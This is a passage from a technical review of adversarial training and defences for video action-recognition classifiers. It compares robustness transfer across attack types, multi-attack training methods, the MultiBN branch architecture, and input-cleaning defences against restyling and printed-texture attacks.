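The two values of −1% in the carry-over table are too close to zero to show harm, since the undefended model had almost no accuracy to lose. Image experiments show more clearly that training on one attack type can lower accuracy against others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with 32 attacks of five types. One type was elastic deformation, which shifts pixels along a smooth field. Training on large elastic deformations raised accuracy against them but lowered it against all the other attack types.

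A proof in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* shows how robustness to one attack type can conflict with robustness to another. It uses an artificial two-class task in which one input feature is a strong clue to the class and many others are weak clues. A model that relies on the strong feature can withstand small noise on every input, but an attacker who may shift the picture slightly can move that feature. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction allow 49 possible positions. The model can withstand these shifts by relying on the weak features instead, but then small noise can change its answer. In this task, robustness to one kind of change nearly rules out robustness to the other. Real videos contain more usable clues, so the conflict need not be as severe.

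Kang and colleagues also warn against judging transfer from a single attack size. They could make two of their attack types look stronger than they were by deliberately choosing an unsuitable range of sizes. Lo and Patel's matrix has only one size for each attack, so the 96% carry-over to salt-and-pepper noise applies only to noise on 100 pixels per frame. At 1,000 pixels, the noise would be about five times as strong as the dense training attack on the rough measure above, and the carry-over would probably be much lower.

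*Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) describes a deepfake detector trained on changes to a video's frequency spectrum. The detector gained some robustness to 20-step PGD on the pixels, which was not used in training, but its performance dropped substantially when the attack budget rose from 2/255 to 4/255.

### Nine other attacks

Wang and colleagues report much better transfer. They trained three networks on dense attacks with ε = 8/255 and tested them against nine attacks they describe as unseen. "Adversarial framing" and "frame border" both change the edges of the frame. Temporal translation is a method for making perturbations computed on one video model work on others. The table compares ordinary training with PGD training on UCF-101.

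| Test attack | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, PGD | Pre-activation ResNet-18, ordinary | Pre-activation ResNet-18, PGD | Video Swin, ordinary | Video Swin, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 42.5% | 50.4% | 40.0% | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| Rectangle | 15.3% | 35.4% | 18.7% | 34.8% | 7.4% | 31.1% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.2% | 27.4% | 2.0% | 17.5% | 0.7% | 29.6% |
| Adversarial framing | 1.1% | 24.4% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 5.4% | 25.5% |
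| Frame border | 0.1% | 35.4% | 2.2% | 28.4% | 40.1% | 49.5% |
| Frame saliency, one-shot | 12.2% | 35.6% | 11.8% | 27.3% | 19.3% | 31.1% |
| Frame saliency, iterative | 12.5% | 35.8% | 12.6% | 27.1% | 20.7% | 31.2% |
| Sparse, few frames | 1.7% | 29.6% | 6.9% | 18.4% | 5.4% | 24.1% |
| Masked PGD | 4.0% | 35.9% | 7.9% | 27.6% | 4.2% | 26.8% |
| Temporal translation | 5.6% | 33.7% | 4.7% | 32.9% | 10.1% | 38.6% |

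PGD training raises accuracy in all 27 attacked combinations. On ResNet-18, the PGD-trained model keeps 83% of its clean accuracy under the rectangle attack and 57% under adversarial framing. Lo and Patel's PGD-trained model keeps 6% under the rectangle attack and less than 1% under adversarial framing.

Some of the nine "unseen" attacks are not entirely new to the model. One-shot frame saliency applies the fast gradient sign method to every frame, and temporal translation also spreads a faint change over the whole clip. If their budgets were no larger than 8/255, every perturbation they can produce was already allowed in training, so they would test only a different way of searching for the same kind of change.

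The next table covers both datasets and all the training methods. Each cell gives the average result over the nine attacks, with the lowest in brackets.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | PGD | OUDefend | Adaptive | VFAT-S | VFAT-WS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, ResNet-18 | 5.8% (0.1%) | 32.6% (24.4%) | 31.0% (17.8%) | 31.7% (22.9%) | 35.8% (28.8%) | 36.6% (28.8%) |
| UCF-101, Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 7.4% (0.0%) | 25.1% (11.7%) | 31.3% (22.2%) | 31.5% (25.3%) | 32.4% (20.9%) | 41.1% (37.8%) |
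| UCF-101, Video Swin | 12.6% (0.7%) | 31.9% (24.1%) | 31.6% (18.8%) | 26.8% (15.3%) | 36.8% (21.4%) | 41.5% (35.4%) |
| HMDB-51, ResNet-18 | 7.9% (1.5%) | 20.5% (11.1%) | 20.4% (10.3%) | 22.0% (16.0%) | 26.4% (16.4%) | 30.7% (23.5%) |
| HMDB-51, Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 7.0% (0.5%) | 24.6% (15.8%) | 19.3% (11.6%) | 25.1% (14.5%) | 30.3% (22.1%) | 32.2% (26.1%) |
| HMDB-51, Video Swin | 10.3% (0.1%) | 20.0% (9.8%) | 20.7% (11.1%) | 19.7% (7.1%) | 32.6% (25.5%) | 34.6% (27.2%) |

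VFAT-WS has the highest average in every row, and its worst result is at least as high as any other method's. The ranking of the other methods depends on the network. OUDefend beats PGD training by six points on the pre-activation ResNet but not on the other two UCF-101 networks.

The HMDB-51 results for PGD training, OUDefend and the adaptive method provide little evidence about transfer, because in 52 of the 81 cases the model was more accurate under attack than on clean videos. The same anomaly appears in Wang and colleagues' main PGD tests. The UCF-101 results have far fewer such cases, so they are better for comparison with Lo and Patel's.

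### Why the two studies disagree

The attacks themselves differ in strength between studies. Lo and colleagues used the same attack settings as Lo and Patel on a 3D ResNet-18, the architecture that Wang and colleagues also tested. The rectangle attack reduced the accuracy of Lo and colleagues' undefended model from 76.9% on clean videos to 0.2%, while Wang and colleagues' fell from 51.1% to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues' rectangle attack was therefore much weaker, and the choice of network doesn't explain the difference. Their salt-and-pepper attack was, if anything, stronger, leaving 0.2% accuracy compared with 4.4% in Lo and colleagues' test. These differences fit the results after PGD training, where the rectangle is the harder attack for Lo and Patel's model and salt-and-pepper noise is the harder one for Wang and colleagues'.

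Wang and colleagues' frame saliency attacks also look weak. They left an undefended ResNet-18 with about 12% accuracy, whereas Kinfu and Vidal's versions reduced their own undefended model's accuracy to zero on 100 videos.

The border results are harder to explain. Adversarial framing breaks the undefended model in both studies, but after PGD training, accuracy under this attack is 24.4% in one study and 0.6% in the other. The two attacks may differ in strength. A moderate attack and a very strong one can both fool an undefended model on almost every video, so the difference appears only when the attacks are used on a more robust model. If Wang and colleagues limited the border to small changes, PGD training would already have covered many of them. This is a guess, because they don't report the size, budget or number of steps for any of their nine attacks.

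Their own results show how much such settings can matter. Adversarial framing and frame border both attack the edges of the video, yet the undefended Video Swin Transformer has 5.4% accuracy under the first and 40.1% under the second. That gap of about 35 points is larger than the unexplained gap between the studies.

The training budget probably contributes too, since Wang and colleagues trained with ε = 8/255, twice Lo and Patel's budget. On the rough measure of strength, Lo and Patel's rectangle would still be 2.3 times as strong as this training attack, and their border more than ten times as strong. Doubling the budget might therefore help against rectangles, but it is unlikely to raise accuracy under a full-range border from 0.6% to 24.4%.

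Experiments on images also suggest that a larger training budget has limited value. The eyeglass frames in Wu and colleagues' tests covered 6.5% of the image, close to the rectangle's 7.2%. The best PGD-trained face-recognition models used ε = 8/255 and had less than 40% accuracy under strong attacks and less than 70% on clean images. Models whose training budget rose in stages to 32/255 were more accurate on clean images but far less robust to the eyeglasses. On stop signs with stickers, most PGD-trained models were at best slightly better than the undefended one, and the best had less than 50% accuracy. PGD training can give partial protection against a small, strong patch, but how much depends on the task and the training method.

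The two studies probably also started from different weights. Lo and Patel used pretrained weights and a learning rate of 0.0005. Wang and colleagues don't describe their starting weights, but their learning rates of up to 0.2 on ResNet-18 and their clean accuracy of only 51.1% after ordinary training suggest that they trained from random weights. Pretraining affects robustness to unfamiliar perturbations. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports on 240 combinations of pretrained image network, loss and fine-tuning method, trained on faint dense attacks and tested on other kinds of noise and distortion. Convolutional networks pretrained with labels on large datasets often did best. But every network in that study was pretrained, and none of the test attacks was a patch or a border, so the study doesn't show whether starting from random weights would help or hurt here.

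Wang and colleagues' model has lower clean accuracy than Lo and Patel's, which makes its transfer look better when expressed as a share of clean accuracy. But that doesn't explain its higher absolute accuracy under the rectangle attack, which is 35.4% compared with 5.0% for Lo and Patel's model.

The most likely explanation is that weaker test attacks account for much of the gap and the larger training budget for some of the rest. Researchers could check this by training the same network at both budgets, from pretrained and from random weights, and attacking all four versions with Lo and Patel's published settings. Plinskiy and colleagues' benchmark now supports UCF-101, but its 14 attacks don't include the rectangle, the border or salt-and-pepper noise, so someone would have to add them.

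### What a practitioner can expect

Lo and Patel's results justify treating a classifier trained only on faint dense perturbations as unprotected against full-range stickers and borders. They also suggest that training on dense PGD can replace training on sparse pixel noise, at least for about 100 random pixels per frame. For a developer who expects both stickers and borders but can train on only one, rectangles at random positions are the better choice. A faint dense attack will still fool the resulting model on most videos.

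Wang and colleagues' results suggest that dense adversarial training will usually leave a model less vulnerable to other attacks than ordinary training would. They also support choosing VFAT-WS over the four other methods. But they aren't grounds for expecting 35% accuracy against a sticker, because the paper doesn't make clear how large or strong the rectangle was.

Developers can settle the question for their own model without further training. The first step is to run the rectangle and border attacks on an undefended copy, using the full colour range and increasing the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. Lo and Patel's settings reduced the accuracy of undefended models to below 2%. If the undefended copy still gets 15% of the videos right, the attack is too weak to be much of a test of the trained model.

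## Training on several attack types at once

A developer who expects several types of attack can train on all of them, but the defences against each type share the same weights and can interfere with one another. Researchers have proposed several ways of combining the types in training. MultiBN, a defence for video by Lo and Patel, also gives each kind of input its own small set of weights.

### Four ways to combine attacks

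Let S₁ to S_N be the sets of perturbations that N attack types allow. *AVG* attacks each clip with every type and adds up the losses:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\delta_i\in S_i} L\big(F_\theta(X+\delta_i),y\big)\Big]$$

*MAX* also runs every attack, but trains only on the one that produced the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le N}\;\max_{\delta_i\in S_i} L\big(F_\theta(X+\delta_i),y\big)\Big]$$

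*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* introduced two methods, AVG and MAX. If dense PGD raises the loss on a clip to 1.2 and a rectangle raises it to 3.0, AVG trains on both altered clips, while MAX trains only on the one with the rectangle because its loss is higher.

*MSD* (multi steepest descent), introduced in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, builds a single perturbation. At every step it tries one move of each type and keeps the result with the highest loss:

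$$\delta_i^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{S_i}\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_i(\delta^{(t)})\big),\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_i^{(t+1)}} L\big(F_\theta(X+\delta_i^{(t+1)}),y\big)$$

Here v_i is the step that attack i would take from the current perturbation, and Π projects the result back into that attack's allowed set.

*Adaptive AT* draws one attack type at random for each batch, with a probability proportional to the model's current average loss under that attack. Kinfu and Vidal also use it to vary the attack budget.

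The next table counts the work for one clip and one weight update, with N = 2 attack types and K = 5 steps.

| Method | Forward-and-backward passes | Further forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One attack type | K + 1 = 6 | 0 |
| AVG | N(K + 1) = 12 | 0 |
| MAX | NK + 1 = 11 | N = 2 |
| MSD | K + 1 = 6 | NK = 10 |
| Adaptive AT | K + 1 = 6 | 0 |

MSD needs only one gradient per step, because every attack type starts from the same perturbation. Adaptive AT also must run all the attacks on the training clips whenever it updates the probabilities. If it updates them every ten epochs, as in the version for budgets, the extra work averages about one pass per clip per epoch.

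AVG can leave a model vulnerable to one attack, because the total loss can be low even when the loss under that attack is high. MAX does not train the model on an attack as long as another one is stronger. In the image experiments that introduced MSD, which used three kinds of budget, MAX had higher union accuracy than AVG on MNIST (42.1% against 34.9%) but lower on CIFAR-10 (34.9% against 40.6%). Both needed careful tuning. On MNIST, only a tenth of the settings tried for MAX gave more than 40%, and on CIFAR-10 both methods did best when one of the three training budgets was smaller than the test budget. MSD was easier to tune and reached 47.0% on CIFAR-10.

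Training on several attack types can also cause gradient masking. On MNIST, models trained with AVG and MAX looked robust under gradient-based attacks but did much worse under attacks that use no gradients. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* traces this to filters in the first layer that output zero until a pixel exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold the gradient is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow toward larger changes that would exceed it.

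Even without masking, a combined model is usually less robust than separate ones. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, separate models had 71.0% accuracy under faint dense noise and 66.2% under an attack that concentrates its changes on fewer pixels. If the two defenses did not conflict, a single model could have reached 66.2% against both, but MAX training reached 61.1%.

Adaptive AT may use most of its batches on an attack that the model can't learn to resist, such as a very wide border, because the loss on that attack stays high.

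### Why mixed inputs upset batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the features in each channel on a similar scale:

$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel over the current batch. At test time, the layer uses running averages of these values. The network learns the scale γ and the offset β like any other weights.

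Suppose one channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean clips, and mean 2 and standard deviation 3 on attacked clips. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 1 and standard deviation 2.45. After normalisation (before γ and β), the clean clips have mean −0.41 and standard deviation 0.41, and the attacked clips have mean +0.41 and standard deviation 1.22. The shared statistics normalise neither group to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the next layer receives inputs from two different distributions.

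Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that this mixing can destroy robustness. They trained a large image network on ImageNet with ε = 16/255 and tested it with 2,000 steps of PGD. Training on attacked images alone gave 39.2% robust accuracy. Adding clean images reduced this to 20.9% when both kinds of image shared normalisation layers, and to 38.3% when each kind had its own. When the training attack had only five steps, the number that Lo and Patel use, robust accuracy was about 0% with shared layers and 31% with separate ones.

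Later experiments suggest that the statistics are only part of the explanation. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images and separated either μ and σ, γ and β, or all four.

| Separate for clean and attacked images | Ten-step PGD, ε = 8 | AutoAttack, ε = 8 | AutoAttack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
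| Nothing | 49.75% | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| μ and σ | 49.39% | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| γ and β | 50.99% | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| All four | 51.33% | 46.19% | 23.14% |

At the larger budget, separating γ and β worked as well as separating everything, while separating only the statistics gave less than half the robustness. Having a few weights that let the network treat the two kinds of input differently seems to matter most. The four models look equally robust under ten-step PGD, and only AutoAttack shows that the one with shared layers is less robust.

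### How MultiBN works

MultiBN replaces each batch-normalisation layer with three parallel branches. Each branch has its own μ, σ, γ and β, so MultiBN should help under either explanation. The first branch is for clean clips. The second is for Lp-bounded attacks, which limit the size or number of the changes, and trains on dense PGD. The third is for physically realisable attacks, which imitate objects placed in front of the camera, and trains on rectangles. All three branches share the same convolutional filters.

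At test time the model has to work out which kind of clip it has received. A detector, which is a separate 3D ResNet-18, classifies the clip as clean, Lp-bounded or physically realisable. Simply using the branch with the highest score would block the gradient, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice as it is. MultiBN therefore uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax, which turns the scores into weights and blends the outputs of the branches:

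$$\rho_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{3}\exp\big((\log\pi_j+G_j)/\tau\big)},\qquad \hat z=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\rho_k z_k$$

Here π_i is the detector's score for type i, G_i is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and z_k is the output of branch k. Lowering the temperature τ moves the weights closer to an all-or-nothing choice. Without noise, scores of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 give weights equal to the scores at τ = 1, and weights of about 0.003, 0.994 and 0.003 at τ = 0.5. Lo and Patel used τ = 1, so unless the detector is very confident, the less suitable branches also contribute.

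The classifier and the detector D train together. With δ₀ = 0 for the clean clip, δ₁ for dense PGD and δ₂ for the rectangle, the loss is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\Big[L\big(F_\theta(X+\delta_i),y\big)+\lambda\,L\big(D(X+\delta_i),i\big)\Big]$$

The first term penalizes errors in the action label, and the second penalizes errors in the input type. Lo and Patel set λ to 0.1. The training attacks raise only the first term. One update takes 13 forward-and-backward passes, five for each of the two attacks and three for the weights. Each pass runs through both networks.

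The extra branches add very few parameters, but the detector is a second network with about 33 million parameters, according to Lo and colleagues.

*Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar defence for images. It has four branches, one for clean images and one for each of three perturbation norms. Each normalisation layer has a small gate that estimates the attack type from that layer's features, instead of one detector for the whole network. Liu and colleagues report gains of 10 to 20 points over earlier defences.

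### Results on two models and two datasets

Lo and Patel compared MultiBN with AVG, MAX, MSD and TRADES, a loss that penalises differences between a model's predictions on the clean and attacked clip. All the methods trained on clean clips, dense PGD and rectangles, with the border and salt-and-pepper attacks held out. These are the results for 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF-101:

| Training | Clean | Dense PGD | Rectangle | Border | Salt-and-pepper | Union |
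|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean videos only | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 82.3% | 29.0% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 42.2% | 1.9% |
| AVG | 68.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 49.6% | 17.3% |
| MAX | 72.8% | 32.5% | 31.0% | 5.8% | 49.4% | 5.5% |
| MSD | 70.2% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 56.0% | 0.7% |
| MultiBN | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 34.8% |

MultiBN has twice the union accuracy of AVG and higher clean accuracy. Still, it misclassifies about two videos in three under at least one of the five conditions, and its clean accuracy is 14.8 points lower than with ordinary training.

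The order of the methods by union accuracy is almost the same on a second network, 3D Wide ResNet-50, and on HMDB-51 with the original network:

| Setting | Training | Clean | Dense PGD | Rectangle | Border | Salt-and-pepper | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, Wide ResNet-50 | AVG | 74.5% | 43.1% | 55.6% | 3.5% | 57.2% | 3.5% |
| | MAX | 76.0% | 32.5% | 12.2% | 2.3% | 39.2% | 1.9% |
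| | MSD | 71.0% | 46.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 61.1% | 0.2% |
| | MultiBN | 77.4% | 46.5% | 59.9% | 48.1% | 56.7% | 37.8% |
| HMDB-51, ResNeXt-101 | AVG | 39.0% | 14.3% | 17.1% | 2.8% | 26.2% | 1.4% |
| | MAX | 48.6% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0.0% |
| | MSD | 41.4% | 18.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 31.2% | 0.0% |
| | MultiBN | 51.1% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 7.8% | 29.9% | 5.0% |

On HMDB-51, MultiBN again comes first, but a model that withstands all the attacks on one video in twenty offers little practical protection.

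Most of MultiBN's lead in union accuracy comes from the border attack. On Wide ResNet-50, MultiBN beats AVG by only 3.4 points under dense PGD and 4.3 points under the rectangle, the two attacks that both methods trained on. Under the border attack it leads by 44.6 points. AVG's accuracy under that attack is 3.5%, so its union accuracy can't be higher than that. On CIFAR-10 images, where AVG and MAX are much more robust to the border attack, MultiBN's union accuracy is 36.9%, compared with 33.7% for MAX.

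Adding clean clips may also have hurt the baselines. AVG, MAX and MSD originally train only on attacked inputs, but Lo and Patel added the clean loss because they also wanted good clean accuracy. The baselines therefore mix clean and attacked clips in shared normalisation layers, which Xie and Yuille found harmful. A comparison without clean clips would show how much of MultiBN's lead depends on adding them.

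MSD probably fails against rectangles for another reason. Its results resemble those of a model trained on dense PGD alone, which suggests that it hardly ever trained on rectangles. Suppose the first dense step raises the loss to 2.0 and the first rectangle step raises it to 1.5. MSD keeps the dense perturbation. To switch to the rectangle at the next step, it would have to erase every change outside the rectangle, which would undo most of the first step, so it chooses the dense step again. A rectangle might have reached a loss of 5.0 after five steps, but MSD never takes those steps. This is less of a problem for the three norms MSD was designed for, because their allowed sets all contain small changes spread over the picture.

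### What automatic selection loses

Lo and Patel also trained a version without the detector, in which they chose the branch by hand. The table shows how each branch of that version performs when both the attack and the classification use that branch. The last two rows compare the best manual choice with the automatic model. All results are for ResNeXt-101 on UCF-101.

| Branch | Clean | Dense PGD | Rectangle | Border | Salt-and-pepper | Union |
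|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.7% | 21.3% | 13.5% | 5.9% | 23.8% | – |
| Lp-bounded | 79.0% | 46.4% | 7.7% | 1.9% | 60.4% | – |
| Physically realisable | 83.0% | 23.5% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 26.6% | – |
| Correct branch, chosen by hand | 83.7% | 46.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 40.7% |
| Automatic selection | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 34.8% |

Compared with manual selection, automatic selection lowers union accuracy by 5.9 points and clean accuracy by 9.5 points. The manual figures are only a reference point, since nobody running the classifier would know the attack type in advance.

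The automatic model's lower accuracy on clean videos is unlikely to come from choosing the wrong branch. In the manual version, even the least suitable branch classifies 79.0% of clean videos correctly, compared with 74.2% for the automatic model. Blending the branches or training the detector together with the classifier may have lowered the accuracy. Lo and Patel could test whether blending is the cause by lowering τ after training, or by using only the highest-scoring branch.

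The choice of branch matters far more for attacked videos than for clean ones. Sending a border attack to the Lp-bounded branch lowers accuracy from 57.0% to 1.9%. On clean videos, the clean branch is only 0.7 points more accurate than the branch for physically realisable attacks, so a model with two branches might do about as well and give the detector an easier task.

### How new the held-out attacks are

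MultiBN has 44.3% accuracy under the border attack and 53.7% under salt-and-pepper noise. Lo and Patel call these attacks unforeseen, but each closely resembles an attack used in training, so the results are weak evidence of general robustness. A model trained only on rectangles does better under the border attack, with 54.0% accuracy, and one trained only on dense PGD does better under salt-and-pepper noise, with 67.1%.

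The method with separate branches does keep much of both transfers in one model. AVG trains on the same two attacks, but its accuracy under the border attack is only 18.5% on ResNeXt-101 and 3.5% on Wide ResNet-50. Separate branches evidently help the network retain what it learns from rectangles.

These results don't cover attacks that belong to neither group. The detector always divides the weight among the three known types, so if an attacker slightly warped a clip's frames, for example, the clip would still go through branches that have never trained on anything similar.

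### Whether the test attacks were strong enough

Kinfu and Vidal object that MultiBN was tested only against weak attacks, though they don't attack it themselves. Lo and Patel used five-step attacks for their tables, but they also varied the number of steps and the size of each attack, and MultiBN stayed more accurate than AVG throughout. Accuracy fell as the attack budgets grew and reached 0% when they removed the limits.

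These checks rule out the crudest kinds of gradient masking, but they don't confirm the 34.8%. Lo and Patel report no random restarts and no results under AutoAttack. In the image experiments with MSD, ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The error can be much larger, as with Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with shared normalisation layers, which had an accuracy of 49.75% under ten-step PGD and 7.03% under AutoAttack. Their model with separate layers lost only about five points. Stronger attacks might therefore reduce accuracy more for AVG and MAX than for MultiBN, which would lower all the figures but leave the ranking unchanged.

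Lo and Patel also designed an adaptive attack that tries to mislead the detector as well as the classifier:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\Big[L\big(F_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,L\big(D(X+\delta),i\big)\Big]$$

Here i is the true input type. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary attack, which already uses gradients through the detector because the whole model is differentiable. Accuracy rose as λ moved away from zero, so the added term made the attack weaker, perhaps because it used steps to fool the detector when they would have been more effective against the classifier. Lo and Patel conclude that the adaptive attack fails to break MultiBN, but the result doesn't show this, since an attacker can always choose λ = 0.

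The results for the separate branches suggest a better test. An attacker could pick one wrong branch, maximize the detector's score for it, then attack the classifier through that branch while keeping the score high. Repeating this for each wrong branch, with many steps and several restarts, would show how much of MultiBN's robustness depends on the detector.

Models trained on several attack types can also be less accurate when an attacker combines them. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, a CIFAR-10 model trained on both pixel noise and small rotations had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one of them, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. MultiBN has no correct branch for a video with both faint noise and a sticker, and Lo and Patel don't test such videos.

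The black-box test applied perturbations computed on an ordinary Wide ResNet-50 to the defended ResNeXt-101. MultiBN had 63.5% union accuracy, compared with 57.9% for MAX and 56.2% for AVG. But the transferred attacks were weak. Dense PGD lowered AVG's accuracy only from 68.9% to 68.4%. An attack that queries the defended model directly would be more informative.

### Four training attacks and a held-out flicker

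Kinfu and Vidal held out flickering, an attack that differs more from the training attacks. They used Adaptive AT to train on two forms of frame saliency, masked PGD, and the frame border. Each result under attack is an average over three settings on 100 UCF-101 videos.

| Condition | Undefended | Adaptive AT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.0% | 92.6% | −0.4 |
| Frame saliency, one-shot | 0.0% | 74.4% | +74.4 |
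| Frame saliency, iterative | 0.0% | 74.9% | +74.9 |
| Masked PGD | 7.0% | 67.5% | +60.5 |
| Frame border | 0.0% | 80.2% | +80.2 |
| Flickering (held out) | 42.3% | 53.1% | +10.8 |

The gain under flickering is less than a fifth of the smallest gain under a training attack. The trained model is also least accurate under flickering, although flickering did the least damage to the undefended model. The gain may partly be chance. With 100 videos, each of the two accuracies has a standard error of about five points, so if the samples are independent, the gain is only 1.5 times its own standard error. If both models faced the same videos, the comparison is more precise, but Kinfu and Vidal don't give the results for individual videos needed to work out by how much. The gains of 60 to 80 points under the training attacks are far too large to be chance.

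Clean accuracy barely changed, which is surprising because Adaptive AT over budgets lowered it to 54.5% on the full test set. Masked and border attacks are easier to learn from because they leave most of the picture intact, but one-shot frame saliency changes every frame. The paper gives no union accuracy for the attack types and no results with more steps or random restarts, so the results for the four training attacks are best treated as upper limits until someone runs those tests.

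### Models without batch normalisation

Video transformers usually have layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each input, so clean and attacked clips can't distort each other's statistics. If that distortion were the only problem with training on a mixture of clips, a transformer wouldn't need separate branches.

In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) found that training on a mixture also failed for an image transformer, ViT-B16. They trained it on clean and attacked ImageNet images, with an attack budget of 4/255. When both kinds of image shared all the weights, the model had 82.37% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Giving each kind its own scales and offsets in the normalisation layers raised robust accuracy to 50.02%.

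An even smaller change worked about as well. The transformer has a classification token, a learned list of 768 numbers that it processes together with the image patches. Rebuffi and colleagues trained one token for clean images and another for attacked ones, and shared the other 86 million weights. The model had 83.56% clean accuracy with the clean token, and 77.69% clean and 49.87% robust accuracy with the adversarial token. Training on attacked images alone gave 56.19% robust accuracy, so sharing the weights lowers robustness by about six points.

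Branch selection could therefore suit transformers, with tokens in place of normalisation branches, but selection would be a bigger risk than in MultiBN. With the clean token, the image transformer's robust accuracy was 0.01%, so an attacker who can make a detector choose that token will almost always succeed. MultiBN's clean branch keeps 21.3% accuracy under dense PGD.

Rebuffi and colleagues avoid the detector by using a weighted average of the two tokens for every image. Changing the weighting moves the model smoothly between high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Accuracy collapses if the weights of two separately trained networks are averaged instead. A video version of MultiBN built this way would need a third token for rectangles and similar attacks. It is unknown whether one average of three tokens can resist both dense noise and rectangles, because the image experiments never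 combined two attack types in one model.

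## Attacks of a different kind, and defences that clean the input

MultiBN's detector must assign every clip to one of three known types, but some attacks resemble none of them. An attacker can restyle a whole clip, or print a pattern and stick it to an object before filming. Such attacks are too slow to run in a training loop, and the main alternative to adversarial training is to leave the classifier unchanged and clean each clip before classification.

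### Restyled clips, universal noise and printed textures

*StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) attacks a video classifier by giving every frame of a video the colours and textures of another picture. It picks a picture with similar colours, keeps neighbouring frames consistent as it transfers the style, and then adds a small perturbation found by querying the classifier. The attacks used in training limit either how far a pixel value may move or which pixels may change, but style transfer has neither limit. In a study with 160 participants, 51% of responses still rated the attacked videos as natural, compared with 57% for the originals. More than half of the restyled UCF-101 clips fooled a C3D classifier before the attacker sent any queries.

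Geo-Trap, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (2021), searches over a few parameters of geometric transformations instead of over every pixel value. U3D uses one noise pattern for all videos and builds it from procedural noise, which graphics programs use to draw textures. Both attacks search for perturbations in a new way, but they keep every change within a fixed limit, usually 8/255, so dense PGD training with that limit already allows all their perturbations.

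TARA, the printed texture in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, has to fool the model from camera positions that the attacker can't control. For each training video, the method records where the texture would appear in every frame, how perspective would distort it and when a hand would cover it. It then optimises one texture over all these videos. A texture optimised at a fixed position in the middle of the picture fooled models on only 6.6% of new kitchen videos, compared with 41.1% for the full method.

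TARA used a printed texture to change 28.2% of the correct action labels given by V-JEPA2-L, a large pretrained video model. If the texture appears small enough in the video to fit inside the rectangle that Lo and Patel trained on, their training already allows the perturbation in each frame. But the texture moves smoothly with its object, unlike their rectangles. None of TARA's target models was adversarially trained, so it is unknown how much rectangle training would help.

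Training directly on StyleFool isn't practical because its clips take too long to make. Song, Cong and colleagues needed about a week to make 491 of them, roughly 20 minutes each, for *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (2024). At that rate, attacking every UCF-101 training clip once would take more than four months.

### How an adversarially trained baseline did

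Song and colleagues developed a cleaning method, SECVID, and compared it with adversarial training and six other defences. They attacked C3D and I3D classifiers with StyleFool, Geo-Trap and U3D, collected 3,911 clips on which the attacks succeeded, and ran each defence on those clips. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. The first five columns show the accuracy of the adversarially trained classifiers, and the means weight the four settings equally.

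| Attack | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, HMDB-51 | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, HMDB-51 | Mean | SECVID, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleFool, untargeted | 62.4% | 53.1% | 57.0% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 84.9% |
| StyleFool, targeted | 53.2% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 53.8% | 52.8% | 85.2% |
| Geo-Trap, untargeted | 64.5% | 58.5% | 64.9% | 61.9% | 62.5% | 95.2% |
| Geo-Trap, targeted | 61.9% | 60.8% | 58.1% | 61.0% | 60.5% | 87.6% |
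| U3D, untargeted | 47.3% | 38.2% | 49.8% | 41.2% | 44.1% | 88.3% |

The undefended classifiers would score 0% here, because Song and colleagues kept only clips that had fooled them. Adversarial training therefore recovers more than half of the clips, including the restyled ones. SECVID's reported 61.8% advantage is an average of relative gains. The difference is about 33 percentage points, from 55.6% to 88.2%.

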